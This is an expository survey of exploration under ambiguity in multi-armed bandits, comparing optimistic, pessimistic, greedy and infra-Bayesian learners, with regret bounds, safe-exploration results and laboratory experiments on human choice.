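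An optimist that is wrong about B loses little before it switches to A. Suppose B's average falls to 0.40 as the data come in. B's upper bound drops below 0.62 after 31 pulls in all, so the optimist switches after 27 more pulls, losing about 0.10 on each, or 2.7 in total. Nothing corrects the pessimist's mistake about B, because each further pull of A narrows A's margin and leaves B's lower bound at 0.14. Even if every later pull of A failed, A's lower bound would not fall below B's until the 129th failure. If B's true mean is 0.75, the pessimist loses 0.25 per period for as long as it plays.

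A greedy learner, which picks the higher average, also chooses B here, but only because B's first pulls went well. Suppose B's true mean is 0.75 and each learner, having never tried B, pulls it four times before choosing freely. If A's average stays at 0.50, the greedy learner eventually abandons B for good about 14 per cent of the time. The pessimist does so at least 68 per cent of the time, because it leaves B unless all four pulls succeed. The optimist does so less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

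That last chance is small, but it matters over a long enough horizon. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved this for a sequence of shoppers who choose between two products. Each shopper sees all earlier reviews and cares only about their own purchase. They judge each product by some number within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the number of ratings and η is fixed. Whatever numbers they use, there is some chance that all but a few buy the worse product. This chance can shrink exponentially as η rises, but it never reaches zero, so regret grows in proportion to the number of shoppers. To avoid this, optimism has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, which is why UCB1's margin contains ln t.

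No degree of pessimism helps. If the shoppers start with N reviews of each product and the two are close in quality, the chance that everyone buys the worse one is at least of the order of 1/√N, whether the shoppers are pessimistic or greedy. But not everyone has to be an optimist. If only one shopper in ten is, the loss from exploring in Banihashem and colleagues' guarantee for optimists is ten times as large, while the loss from getting stuck has the same form as before. A village of cautious farmers may therefore need only a few optimists, provided everyone can see their harvests.

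The comparison of bounds is somewhat unfair to ambiguity aversion because the pessimist doesn't plan ahead. A maxmin agent that does plan ahead will try an unknown arm if its horizon is long enough and its worst prior gives the arm some chance of being better. But the optimist doesn't plan ahead either. It explores because it adds a margin to each arm's average reward.

### Worst-case payoff and worst-case regret

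Statisticians also want guarantees against the worst case, and their usual definition of it leads to exploration. Suppose a learner has 10,000 periods, a safe arm that pays 0.5 each period and a new arm that could pay anything from 0 to 1. As in the one-trial example, a learner that maximises its worst-case payoff never tries the new arm, since the safe arm guarantees a total of 5,000. If there is no safe arm, all the arms might pay nothing, so every plan has a worst-case payoff of zero and the criterion ranks them all equally.

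If the learner minimises its worst-case regret instead, playing safe does very badly. The new arm might pay 1 every time, in which case the learner would have missed 5,000. This criterion counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so the learner has to try the new arm. Auster and Che's searcher minimised regret for the same reason.

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) give the same reason for using regret in a model where the learner receives free data of unknown quality. A single signal points to one of two equally likely states and is right with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Under a maxmin criterion, the worst case is that the signal is worthless, so the learner ignores it and keeps its belief at 0.5. A learner that minimises regret compares itself with someone who knows the signal's accuracy. If it moves its belief to a, the squared gap between its belief and that person's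 is (1 − a)² when the signal is perfect and (a − 0.5)² when it is worthless. These are equal at a = 0.75, so the learner moves its belief to 0.75.

A learner that minimises regret is still somewhat cautious. As the sample grows, Che and colleagues' learner always infers less from the data than someone who knew the signal's quality. It eventually learns the truth if the signals are informative, but its error after n signals falls roughly like e^(−C√n), much more slowly than the informed observer's e^(−Cn).

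Maximising the worst-case payoff rules out exploration at every horizon only if the set of possibilities includes a worthless arm. Statisticians usually allow for one, so the choice between maximising worst-case payoff and minimising worst-case regret matters a great deal to them.

### Learning in a rigged casino

The regret criterion still works in a much harsher setting. UCB1 assumes each arm has a fixed mean. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi instead describe a rigged casino whose owner can set each machine's payoff in every period to any number between 0 and 1. The gambler sees only the payoff of the machine they play, and their regret is how much less they earn in total than they would have by always playing the best single machine.

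A gambler whose rule involves no chance does badly if the owner of the machines knows the rule and sets the payoffs. With two machines, the owner can work out each choice in advance and make the chosen machine pay 0 and the other pay 1. The gambler then earns nothing in T plays, while playing the better machine every time would have earned at least T/2. This applies to UCB1, so optimism alone doesn't protect the gambler.

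The solution is to randomise. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced an algorithm called Exp3, which gives each of K arms a weight w, starting at 1. In each period it works as follows:

1. It chooses arm i with probability p_i = (1 − γ) w_i/Σw + γ/K, where γ is a small number.
2. It observes the payoff x of the chosen arm and credits that arm with x/p_i. The other arms get no credit.
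3. It multiplies the chosen arm's weight by exp(γx/(K p_i)).

Dividing by p_i corrects for how rarely the algorithm plays some arms. If it plays an arm a tenth of the time and the arm gives a reward of 0.6, it credits the arm with 6 one time in ten, which averages 0.6. The term γ/K ensures that the algorithm never stops trying any arm. Without it, the algorithm could miss an arm that started badly and improved later.

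If γ is set correctly, Exp3's expected regret after T plays is at most 2.63 √(T K ln K), whatever the owner does. With two arms and 10,000 periods, γ is about 0.009, so Exp3 plays each arm at least 45 times on average. Its expected regret is at most 310. The table compares Exp3 with always playing the safe arm.

| | Always safe | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the new arm always pays 0 | 5,000 | at least 4,690 |
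| Payoff if the new arm always pays 1 | 5,000 | at least 9,690 |
| Largest possible regret | 5,000 | at most 310 |

Exp3 gives up at most 310 of the guaranteed payoff to get nearly all of the possible gain. A maxmin agent that thinks the new arm might be worthless refuses this trade at any horizon, even though the loss in guaranteed payoff per period shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

Regret of order √T grows much faster than the logarithmic regret of Lai and Robbins. The difference comes mainly from when the arms are chosen, since regret can be of order √T even when the arms' means stay fixed. Lai and Robbins fix the arms and let T grow, so the learner eventually has plenty of data to tell them apart. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for arms chosen after T is known. The hardest arms have means that differ by about 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 periods. The learner can barely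 detect such a difference in that time, and choosing the worse arm throughout gives a regret of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

This reasoning depends on bounded payoffs, which ensure that arms that are hard to tell apart have similar means. If an arm pays a million with a probability of one in a million, 10,000 pulls would probably never produce that payoff, although the arm is worth 1 per pull on average. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) showed that under fairly mild conditions on the possible arms, no rule has lower worst-case regret than random guessing. Minimax regret therefore always penalises ignoring an arm that might be good, but it rewards learning only when it is feasible.

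### Where optimism costs too much

UCB1's guarantee was nearly useless over 1,000 plays of two arms, and adding arms weakens it further. At the 10,000th play, the learner must have pulled an arm 74 times for its margin to fall to 0.5. Pulling each of a thousand arms that often would take 74,000 plays, so the learner spends all 10,000 on arms it still knows almost nothing about. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) proved that standard UCB is far from optimal when the number of arms is at least √T, where T is the number of plays. Running UCB on a random sample of about √T arms fixes the theoretical problem, but in their simulations even that version did worse than a greedy rule. When many arms are nearly as good as the best, a greedy learner that is unlucky with one good arm soon finds another. *Be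 Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also found that greedy rules did better with many arms and short horizons, while UCB did better over long ones.

Greedy rules can do better than rules that keep exploring when the horizon is short, even with few arms. Suppose a greedy rule has a 1 per cent chance of settling on an arm with an average reward of 0.50 when the other arm's average is 0.75. Over 1,000 plays, the expected regret from this risk is 2.5, compared with about 12 under the Lai–Robbins formula for a rule that never stops exploring. Over a million plays, the figures are 2,500 and about 24.

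Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, built rules around this trade-off. After one pull of each arm, their learner picks the arm with the highest value of (successes + α)/(pulls + β). With α = β = 4, an arm that fails on its first four pulls still scores 0.5 instead of 0, so the learner may pull it again. Larger values of α and β make it exponentially less likely that the learner gets stuck, but also make it waste more early pulls on bad arms. When Zhou and colleagues tuned the values to the horizon, the rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms in their simulations. The name "greedy" is a little misleading, because their theory requires α/β to be at least the best arm's mean, so every arm starts with an optimistic score. Unlike UCB1, however, the rule doesn't add a growing margin for neglected arms.

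Greedy choice can also succeed because people or problems differ. If farms have different soils and each farmer plants whatever looks best for their own, the district tries many seeds without anyone experimenting on purpose. Banihashem and colleagues cite several proofs that greedy algorithms work well in such settings, but the proofs require strong assumptions, such as payoffs that depend linearly on the circumstances and circumstances that vary enough. In their own model, all shoppers want the same thing, so there are no differences between them to substitute for deliberate exploration.

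An optimistic algorithm may also pass up information that is quick to get. Suppose exactly one of 100 seeds suits a farmer's soil, and a soil test that takes one season would reveal which. The test season earns nothing, so testing is not the best action in any favourable world, and an optimistic algorithm never chooses it. Instead, it tries the seeds one by one and wastes 49.5 seasons on average. *The End of Optimism?* (2016) proved that when one action's payoff carries information about others, optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling can do worse than the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

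Sometimes an optimistic algorithm never corrects its mistake. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Protected Subspace* (2020) gives an example in which the action the algorithm prefers produces no data that could show its guess to be wrong, so it repeats the worse of two actions forever. A pessimistic algorithm can get stuck in the same way, and someone who takes a useless pill against a rare disease is in a similar position.

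The most serious limit on the case for optimism is irreversible harm. That case assumes that a bad trial loses one period's payoff. If a bad new arm instead ruins the learner, who then earns nothing in any of the T periods, trying it loses T/2 compared with the safe arm, exactly as much as missing a good arm. Minimax regret then no longer favours the trial. A learner that minimises maximum regret and can randomise would try the arm with probability one half, while an optimist would still try it for certain. Some algorithms are optimistic about payoffs but pessimistic about constraints such as a budget. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) presents one. Its guarantee covers how far the learner violates its constraints while learning, which is little help if a single violation is fatal.

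### An attitude or a device

An optimistic index values an option by its best plausible case, whereas maxmin uses the worst. An agent that judged Ellsberg's unknown urn by its most favourable composition would prefer it to the known urn for a bet on either colour, as a minority of people do. Optimism in the face of uncertainty, if read as a description of preferences, is therefore ambiguity seeking.

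The designers of these algorithms are not trying to represent such a taste. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call optimism a heuristic, and designers choose the size of the margin to keep regret low. Lai showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that rules based on upper confidence bounds are also optimal over long horizons from a Bayesian point of view. A Bayesian is neutral towards ambiguity, so a neutral agent that wants a high long-run payoff has reason to act much like an optimist. The Gittins index that such an agent gives an arm also usually exceeds the arm's expected payoff.

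Pessimism can also be a device. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) recommends choosing by lower bounds when the learner has a fixed set of data and can't collect more. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 pulls, and 100 others each pay 0.5 on average but have been pulled only twice. Some of the 100 will almost certainly have succeeded both times, so they will have the highest averages by luck. A learner that can keep playing soon discovers this, but one that gets only one choice does better with the lower bounds, which are 0.66 for the well-known arm and 0.13 for a lucky one.

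Choices in the last period therefore help distinguish a love of ambiguity from optimism used as a way to explore. Suppose arm B had succeeded once in four pulls. Its upper bound would be 0.86, still above A's 0.62. With thousands of periods left, someone who picks B may love ambiguity or may only want to learn. With one period left, learning has no further use, so only a love of ambiguity remains as a reason to pick B. UCB1 would pick B even then, because its margin does not depend on how many periods remain. A person's willingness to explore is thus weak evidence of how they feel about ambiguity unless the horizon varies, and an algorithm can use optimism to explore even when its goal is a good worst-case payoff.

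## Algorithms that pursue worst-case goals and still explore

A maxmin agent assumes the worst both about things it could find out by trying, such as whether a seed suits the soil, and about things that no trial will settle, such as next year's weather. A learner can instead test the seed while preparing for bad weather. Several recent algorithms take this approach by seeking a payoff that holds up in the worst case and acting optimistically to find out how high that payoff can be.

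### A guaranteed payoff as the benchmark

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a bandit in which each arm has a set of outcome distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis h assigns a set h(x) to every arm x. One hypothesis is true throughout, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round the learner picks an arm x, nature picks any distribution P from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to x, and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from P and earns r(x, y). Nature's choice may change every round and depend on everything that has happened so far, so the learner can learn about the set but can't predict which distribution nature will pick from it.

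If h is true, arm x guarantees an average reward of

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

which is the maxmin formula applied to a single arm. Let V be the highest of these guarantees. Regret over T rounds is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward, so the learner competes with someone who knows the true sets but not what nature will pick from them.

This setting belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020 for agents whose models are too small to describe the whole world. A hypothesis in this theory can describe one part of the world precisely and leave another part unspecified.

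Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5 in each of 10,000 periods, and a new arm, with payoffs between 0 and 1, is either sturdy or fragile. Whatever the conditions, the new arm's expected payoff in every period is at least 0.6 if it is sturdy and at least 0.2 if it is fragile. A maxmin agent that puts both possibilities in one set never tries the new arm, because the arm's worst-case expected payoff is 0.2 per period. Under Kosoy's benchmark, this agent has a regret of 1,000 if the arm is sturdy.

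An optimistic learner assumes that the arm is sturdy and plays it until its total payoff after t plays falls below 0.6t − 3.03√t, where 3.03 is the square root of ln 10,000, then switches permanently to the safe arm. A sturdy arm has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever failing this test, so the expected regret in that case is at most 0.1. If the arm is fragile, the test stops the learner before it falls more than about 24 behind the safe arm. If conditions are so good that a fragile arm pays 0.8 every time, the learner stays with it, earns more than the benchmark and never finds out that the arm is fragile.

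The benchmark can also be easy to meet. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that knows only that one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round. The agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 per round, even if the first arm keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues call this correct because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. But Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards set by an adversary, protects against this almost as well, because over 10,000 rounds it earns at most 310 less than the guaranteed 4,000. If the first arm always pays 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, Exp3 earns at least 6,690 and the infra-Bayesian agent earns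 4,000.

Kosoy acknowledges that adversarial algorithms such as Exp3 can already handle a small number of arms. The new theory is for problems with too many arms to try one by one. One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic light timings every day. In a very simple version, two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average traffic on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips are fixed but unknown. Nobody can predict how those trips will divide between beach and cinema, and drivers may react abruptly to a small change in the lights.

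The learner estimates the two averages and prepares for the worst division. Because the total wait is the sum of the drivers' waits, the worst division sends all the leisure traffic through the junction where it waits longer. The setting with the best guarantee therefore makes the two waits equal.

### Optimism about which hypothesis is true

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts the upper-confidence-bound rule to sets of distributions. It keeps a confidence set C of hypotheses that fit the data so far, and finds the hypothesis and arm that attain

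max over h in C, max over x, min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

Taking the minimum makes the goal cautious, and taking the maximum over hypotheses makes the algorithm optimistic. IUCB plays the chosen arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink C substantially. It then removes the hypotheses that don't fit this average and chooses again.

As with ordinary optimism, the learner either earns roughly what the chosen hypothesis predicts or gets data that rule that hypothesis out. The predicted reward is at least V while the true hypothesis is in C. The learner can rule out hypotheses only a limited number of times before the remaining ones make similar predictions.

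Kosoy proves this for hypotheses that put linear conditions on the average outcome. Up to logarithmic factors, regret after T rounds is at most of order

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T.

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of conditions each hypothesis imposes, and R is a scale factor. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, because IUCB only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. If false hypotheses make clearly wrong predictions about the arms they recommend, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

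S measures how sharply the conditions cut through the space of possible outcomes. If they only graze its edge, an average outcome can nearly satisfy them and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. A large error about the guaranteed payoff can then look like a small sampling error. Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable.

The regret bounds also depend on what feedback the learner gets. Kosoy's learner sees the whole outcome, such as the traffic on each road, as well as its reward. Kosoy found that the bounds are often poor, even in simple problems, when the reward is the only feedback and each hypothesis just sets a lower limit on the average reward. The example with the sturdy and fragile arms avoids this difficulty because it has only two hypotheses.

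### A pessimist in the betting market

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems. It builds on *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), which introduced the decision-estimation coefficient. When this coefficient is small, a learner can act so that in every round it either has little regret or gains information.

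In the version for sets of distributions, the learner has a current estimate of what each action will produce. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities p that make the following quantity as small as possible for the most troublesome rival model M:

V_M − E_p[f(a)] − γ E_p[D(a)].

V_M is the payoff the learner could guarantee if M were true, and f(a) is the payoff the current estimate predicts for action a. D(a) is the squared distance between the distribution the estimate predicts for a and the nearest distribution that M allows. The learner must therefore either earn about V_M or take actions that would produce evidence against M, and γ sets how much lost payoff a given amount of evidence can offset. If M allows the estimate's prediction for every action, D(a) is always zero and no action is expected to produce evidence against M.

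The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's predictions when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who reliably made money would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible. The predictions therefore can't conflict with the true hypothesis by much for long.

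For ordinary bandits, that would be enough. With sets of distributions, the estimate can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too high. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. The arm pays 0.8, while the estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis because 0.9 is also at least 0.7, but the learner receives less than the estimate every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. This limits the total overestimate over T rounds to the order of √T.

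For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the factor Z² in the regret bound to Z. However, Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient way to compute the learner's choices.

### Learning in problems with states

In a bandit, actions don't affect the situation in later rounds. A Markov decision process has states, such as a robot's position, and each action affects the probabilities of moving to other states. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and nature picks one from the set.

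Most research on learning in robust processes avoids the conflict between caution and exploration by assuming that the learner trains in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. The simulator follows one model at the centre of each set, and the learner must then perform well in a real world that may differ from the simulator. Appel and Kosoy instead study online learning, in which the learner must learn about the sets by acting in the real process.

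The guaranteed payoff is a more useful benchmark here than in simple bandits, because regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length in some robust processes. Appel and Kosoy's benchmark avoids this. With episodes of length H, S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret after T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

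The new bound is lower only once T exceeds S⁷A, after adjusting for the different scales of reward and ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

*Robust Exploratory Stopping Under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Wong and Park, 2025) describes an agent that explores by randomising. The agent decides when to stop, for example when to exercise a financial option, and always values each plan by its worst-case expectation. A bonus for randomness sometimes makes it stop or wait when the other choice looks better. As the bonus shrinks and the paper's approximation becomes finer, the agent's stopping time approaches the best one under ambiguity.

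### When the best guarantee is too hard to compute

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) presents a polynomial-time learner for bandits with sets of distributions. It works when arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

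The learner gives each arm x the score

U(x) = min over y of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)]

and plays the arm with the highest score. The penalty p is small for outcomes that resemble what the learner has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Without it, the score would be the worst payoff of any conceivable outcome. With it, a bad outcome does little to lower an arm's score until the learner has seen something like it, which makes the rule optimistic.

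Kosoy and Pathak show that after n plays of an arm with average outcome ȳ, the regret from those plays is at most about

λ n p(x, ȳ) + n/λ.

The learner can calculate the first term during play. When n p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, it records the new information and chooses again, so each block of plays adds at most about λ + n/λ to regret. There are about log T blocks, because each adds substantially to what the learner knows. Total regret is therefore about λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T makes both terms of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. A simpler version uses blocks of fixed length. It wastes plays on arms that the learner could already have rejected, and its regret is of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak say that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T using their notes.

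Small changes make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the space of probability distributions over finitely many results, or if the arms form a cube. Under standard assumptions about computation, no polynomial-time learner can then have regret that grows at most as fast as T raised to a fixed power less than one. In both cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even when the true hypothesis is known and no exploration is needed. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that arm is easy but learning is hard.

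These limits exclude some of the problems that motivated the theory. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month, and the patient may have any combination of three symptoms, one of them unpredictable. The doctor's outcomes form a simplex, so the efficient algorithm doesn't apply.

### Choosing experiments for the worst case

A scientist who runs an experiment only to learn gives up no payoff from a better arm, so the worst case concerns how much the experiment will reveal. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) start from the usual measure, expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about an unknown quantity. They then let nature distort the scientist's model, with a penalty of β per unit of relative entropy, much as in multiplier preferences.

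The scientist's best response is to discount the evidence:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α = β/(1 + β).

At β = 1, for example, 100 observations count as 50. Lowering β, which means trusting the model less, never raises the value of an experiment. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the value of every experiment goes to zero as β approaches zero. Extreme ambiguity aversion therefore removes the reason to experiment, as it does for the maxmin agent whose interval reaches 0.

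Moderate ambiguity aversion can change which experiment is best. Suppose a scientist considers two theories equally likely. One test identifies the right theory 90 per cent of the time. Another identifies it with certainty half the time and otherwise gives a blank result. If the scientist trusts the model, the first test is worth 0.53 bits of information and the second 0.50. At β = 1 the values are 0.32 and 0.42, so the scientist prefers the second test. The first test loses more value because lowering its accuracy carries only a moderate penalty in the worst-case calculation, whereas a wrong answer from the second test would carry an infinite penalty, since the model rules it out.

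### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues also tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit in which exploration is dangerous. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability is also a trap that sometimes yields −1,000. The reported results imply that this loss occurs on 1 per cent of the trap's pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The trap's average reward is then −9.3, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the agent's regret.

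The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays better but none to whether the world is risky. In each round, it picks the arm with the best worst-case value. The researchers compared it with two Bayesian agents, one greedy and one using Thompson sampling. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, each Bayesian agent's prior probability of a risky world was either correct, at 0.99, or badly wrong, at 0.01. When 1 per cent were risky, the prior was correct.

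| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Thompson, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% risky | Greedy, wrong prior | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Thompson, wrong prior | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
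| 1% risky | Greedy, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Thompson, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with the wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. Both arms look worse if the world is risky, so the agent acts as though it were certain of the risk. A success then suggests that the arm is the trap, so the agent moves to the other arm.

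In a safe world, the cautious agent's median regret is 39.6, close to the maximum of 40, which comes from playing the worse arm in all 100 rounds. The agent never learns that the world is safe, because it avoids the only arm that could show this. It would learn slowly even if it pulled that arm, since 100 pulls of a real trap would still have a 37 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe.

The experiment is weaker evidence for worst-case reasoning than it appears from the 65 per cent figure. A greedy Bayesian prefers the better-paying arm only if it gives a risky world a probability below 0.04, because that arm's expected payoff is 0.7 minus 10 times that probability and the other arm's is 0.3. A prior of 0.05 on a risky world would therefore have protected the Bayesian too. But designers don't always know which small probabilities matter, and the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't require that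 knowledge.

This agent has a cautious goal but, unlike Kosoy's, does not learn optimistically. The difference arises because Aryal and colleagues put safe and risky worlds in one set, so the agent guards against the risk without investigating it. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, an optimistic learner would assume that the world is safe and play the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, this would take 100 pulls on average and result in a regret of about 960. The cautious agent loses 0.4 per round in a safe world, so its worst-case regret exceeds the optimistic learner's over more than about 2,400 rounds.

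### Harm that cannot be undone

That comparison treats a catastrophe as a finite loss after which the learner can continue. The guarantees for Kosoy's bandits and for Appel and Kosoy's episodes similarly assume that every round or episode offers the same opportunities as the last. If the trap destroys the learner, an optimistic learner discovers the danger too late to avoid it.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter (2021), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this danger applies to every learner that explores enough to meet a common standard, asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if its prospects eventually come arbitrarily close to the best available from its current position. The proof covers agents that do so in every environment a computer could simulate. If the real environment never offers prospects close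 to the maximum possible reward, such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their argument resembles Lai and Robbins's reason for returning to arms that look bad. For any action the agent has avoided, there is a possible world that matches all its experience but where that action leads to the highest possible reward forever. An agent that stopped testing such actions would fail in that world, so it must keep testing them for as long as it can, including any that destroy it. Being destroyed doesn't count as failure under the standard, because a destroyed agent does as well as any agent could from its position.

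Exploring less often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent tries a fatal action with probability 1/t in each period t from the second onwards. Its chance of surviving to period T is 1/T, which goes to zero. If it uses 1/t² instead, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving forever. But it would also have a 50 per cent chance of never trying the action if that action were the best one available.

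Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give up this standard. Their agent has a Bayesian posterior over models of the world, takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. Since such an agent explores little, it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human, who explores instead, and learn from what happens.

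They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it asks for help less and less often. Under an assumption about its models, a high enough β also makes it very unlikely that the agent will ever cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events in advance.

For example, suppose the threshold β is 0.99, and the agent gives a probability of 0.98 to a model in which a new arm is harmless and 0.02 to one in which each use has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal. The first model alone doesn't reach the threshold, so the agent also considers the second and avoids the arm. If the mentor uses the arm about 70 times without harm, the probability of the harmless model passes 0.99 and the agent ignores the other one. The agent benefits from this experiment, but the mentor took all the risk and would have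 had about an even chance of dying if the arm had been dangerous. If the mentor also avoids the arm, the probabilities don't change and neither of them learns whether the arm is safe.

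## Laboratory experiments with people

People in laboratory bandit experiments often learn less than they could, and ambiguity aversion is only one possible reason. They may also be impatient, dislike risk, misjudge what a trial would teach them, or suspect that the experimenter has rigged the unknown option. Bandit choices alone rarely separate these causes, since a pessimistic Bayesian refuses the same arms as a maxmin agent. The more useful experiments also, for example, measure ambiguity attitudes separately, put a price on information, or vary the number of choices left.

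### Do people try too little?

Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, asked subjects to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical airlines. Subjects knew one airline's chance of leaving on time and could learn about the other only by flying with it. Their goal was to get as many on-time flights as possible over a fixed number of trips. Compared with the optimal plan, they chose the unknown airline too little when it looked promising and too much when it looked unpromising.

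In the laboratory, people have tried an unknown arm too little when its record was good and too much when its record was bad. Ambiguity aversion explains only the first error. It lowers the value of an unknown arm whatever its record, so it should make people try the arm too little in both cases. Someone who reacts too weakly to the record would make both errors.

People seem to recognise that information has some value. *An experimental analysis of the bandit problem* (Banks, Olson and Porter, 1997) compared a bandit in which the best plan always takes the higher immediate payoff with one in which it never does. Behaviour differed between the two in the direction theory predicts.

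A more recent paper, *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025), found that people experimented too much, at least by one measure. The subjects were 215 American college students, recruited online, who each played 30 bandit problems of about 25 draws. They drew tickets from two or three boxes, and each red ticket paid $0.50. They knew that a box's share of red tickets was equally likely to be anything from none to all. Subjects chose a box with a lower expected payoff than another in 18 to 30 per cent of draws, depending on the version, while an optimal player would do so in 3 to 6 per cent. Yet they chose the box that was actually best in only 59 to 73 per cent of draws, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for an optimal player.

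Draws where two boxes had the same expected payoff but different amounts of evidence partly explain how subjects could experiment more and learn less. For example, one box might have given one red and one blue ticket, and the other three of each. An optimal player takes the box with fewer draws, because another draw from it teaches more and the expected payoff is the same. In the two-box problems, when that box wasn't the one they had just used, subjects took it less than 20 per cent of the time. So although they often left the box that looked best, they apparently didn't do so to learn about the box they knew least about.

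Either ambiguity aversion or habit could explain this. The subjects tended to repeat their previous choice, and in these ties the previous choice was the better-known box. The models that fitted most subjects best combined past rewards or expected payoffs with a bias towards the last box chosen. Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) had also found that some of the simplest choice rules fit people's play in two-armed bandits best, and none of these rules includes an attitude to ambiguity.

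### Low indexes and high prices for information

A low index for an unfamiliar arm can have many causes, so it helps to ask the same person what they would pay to learn about that arm. Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, arrived at this design after two experiments that tested other explanations.

In the first experiment, trying an arm had no separate cost, and all the arms were equally risky once their average payoffs were known. Subjects still experimented less than they should have, so search costs and risk aversion couldn't be the main reason. In the second, subjects reported their Gittins indexes directly. Anderson used these to test for present bias, which means putting disproportionate weight on today's payoff. Present bias could fit the reports only if its level changed over time, but the theory assumes that it is constant.

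The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion, which Anderson defined as a distaste for uncertainty about an arm's average payoff. Subjects gave a Gittins index for an arm and the most they would pay to learn its true average payoff. Each arm's chance of paying came from a beta distribution, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, which hosts a version of the task. Anderson (2012) reports the results for six two-armed bandits. Subjects' indexes were significantly below the optimal level, and the prices they would pay were significantly above the optimal price.

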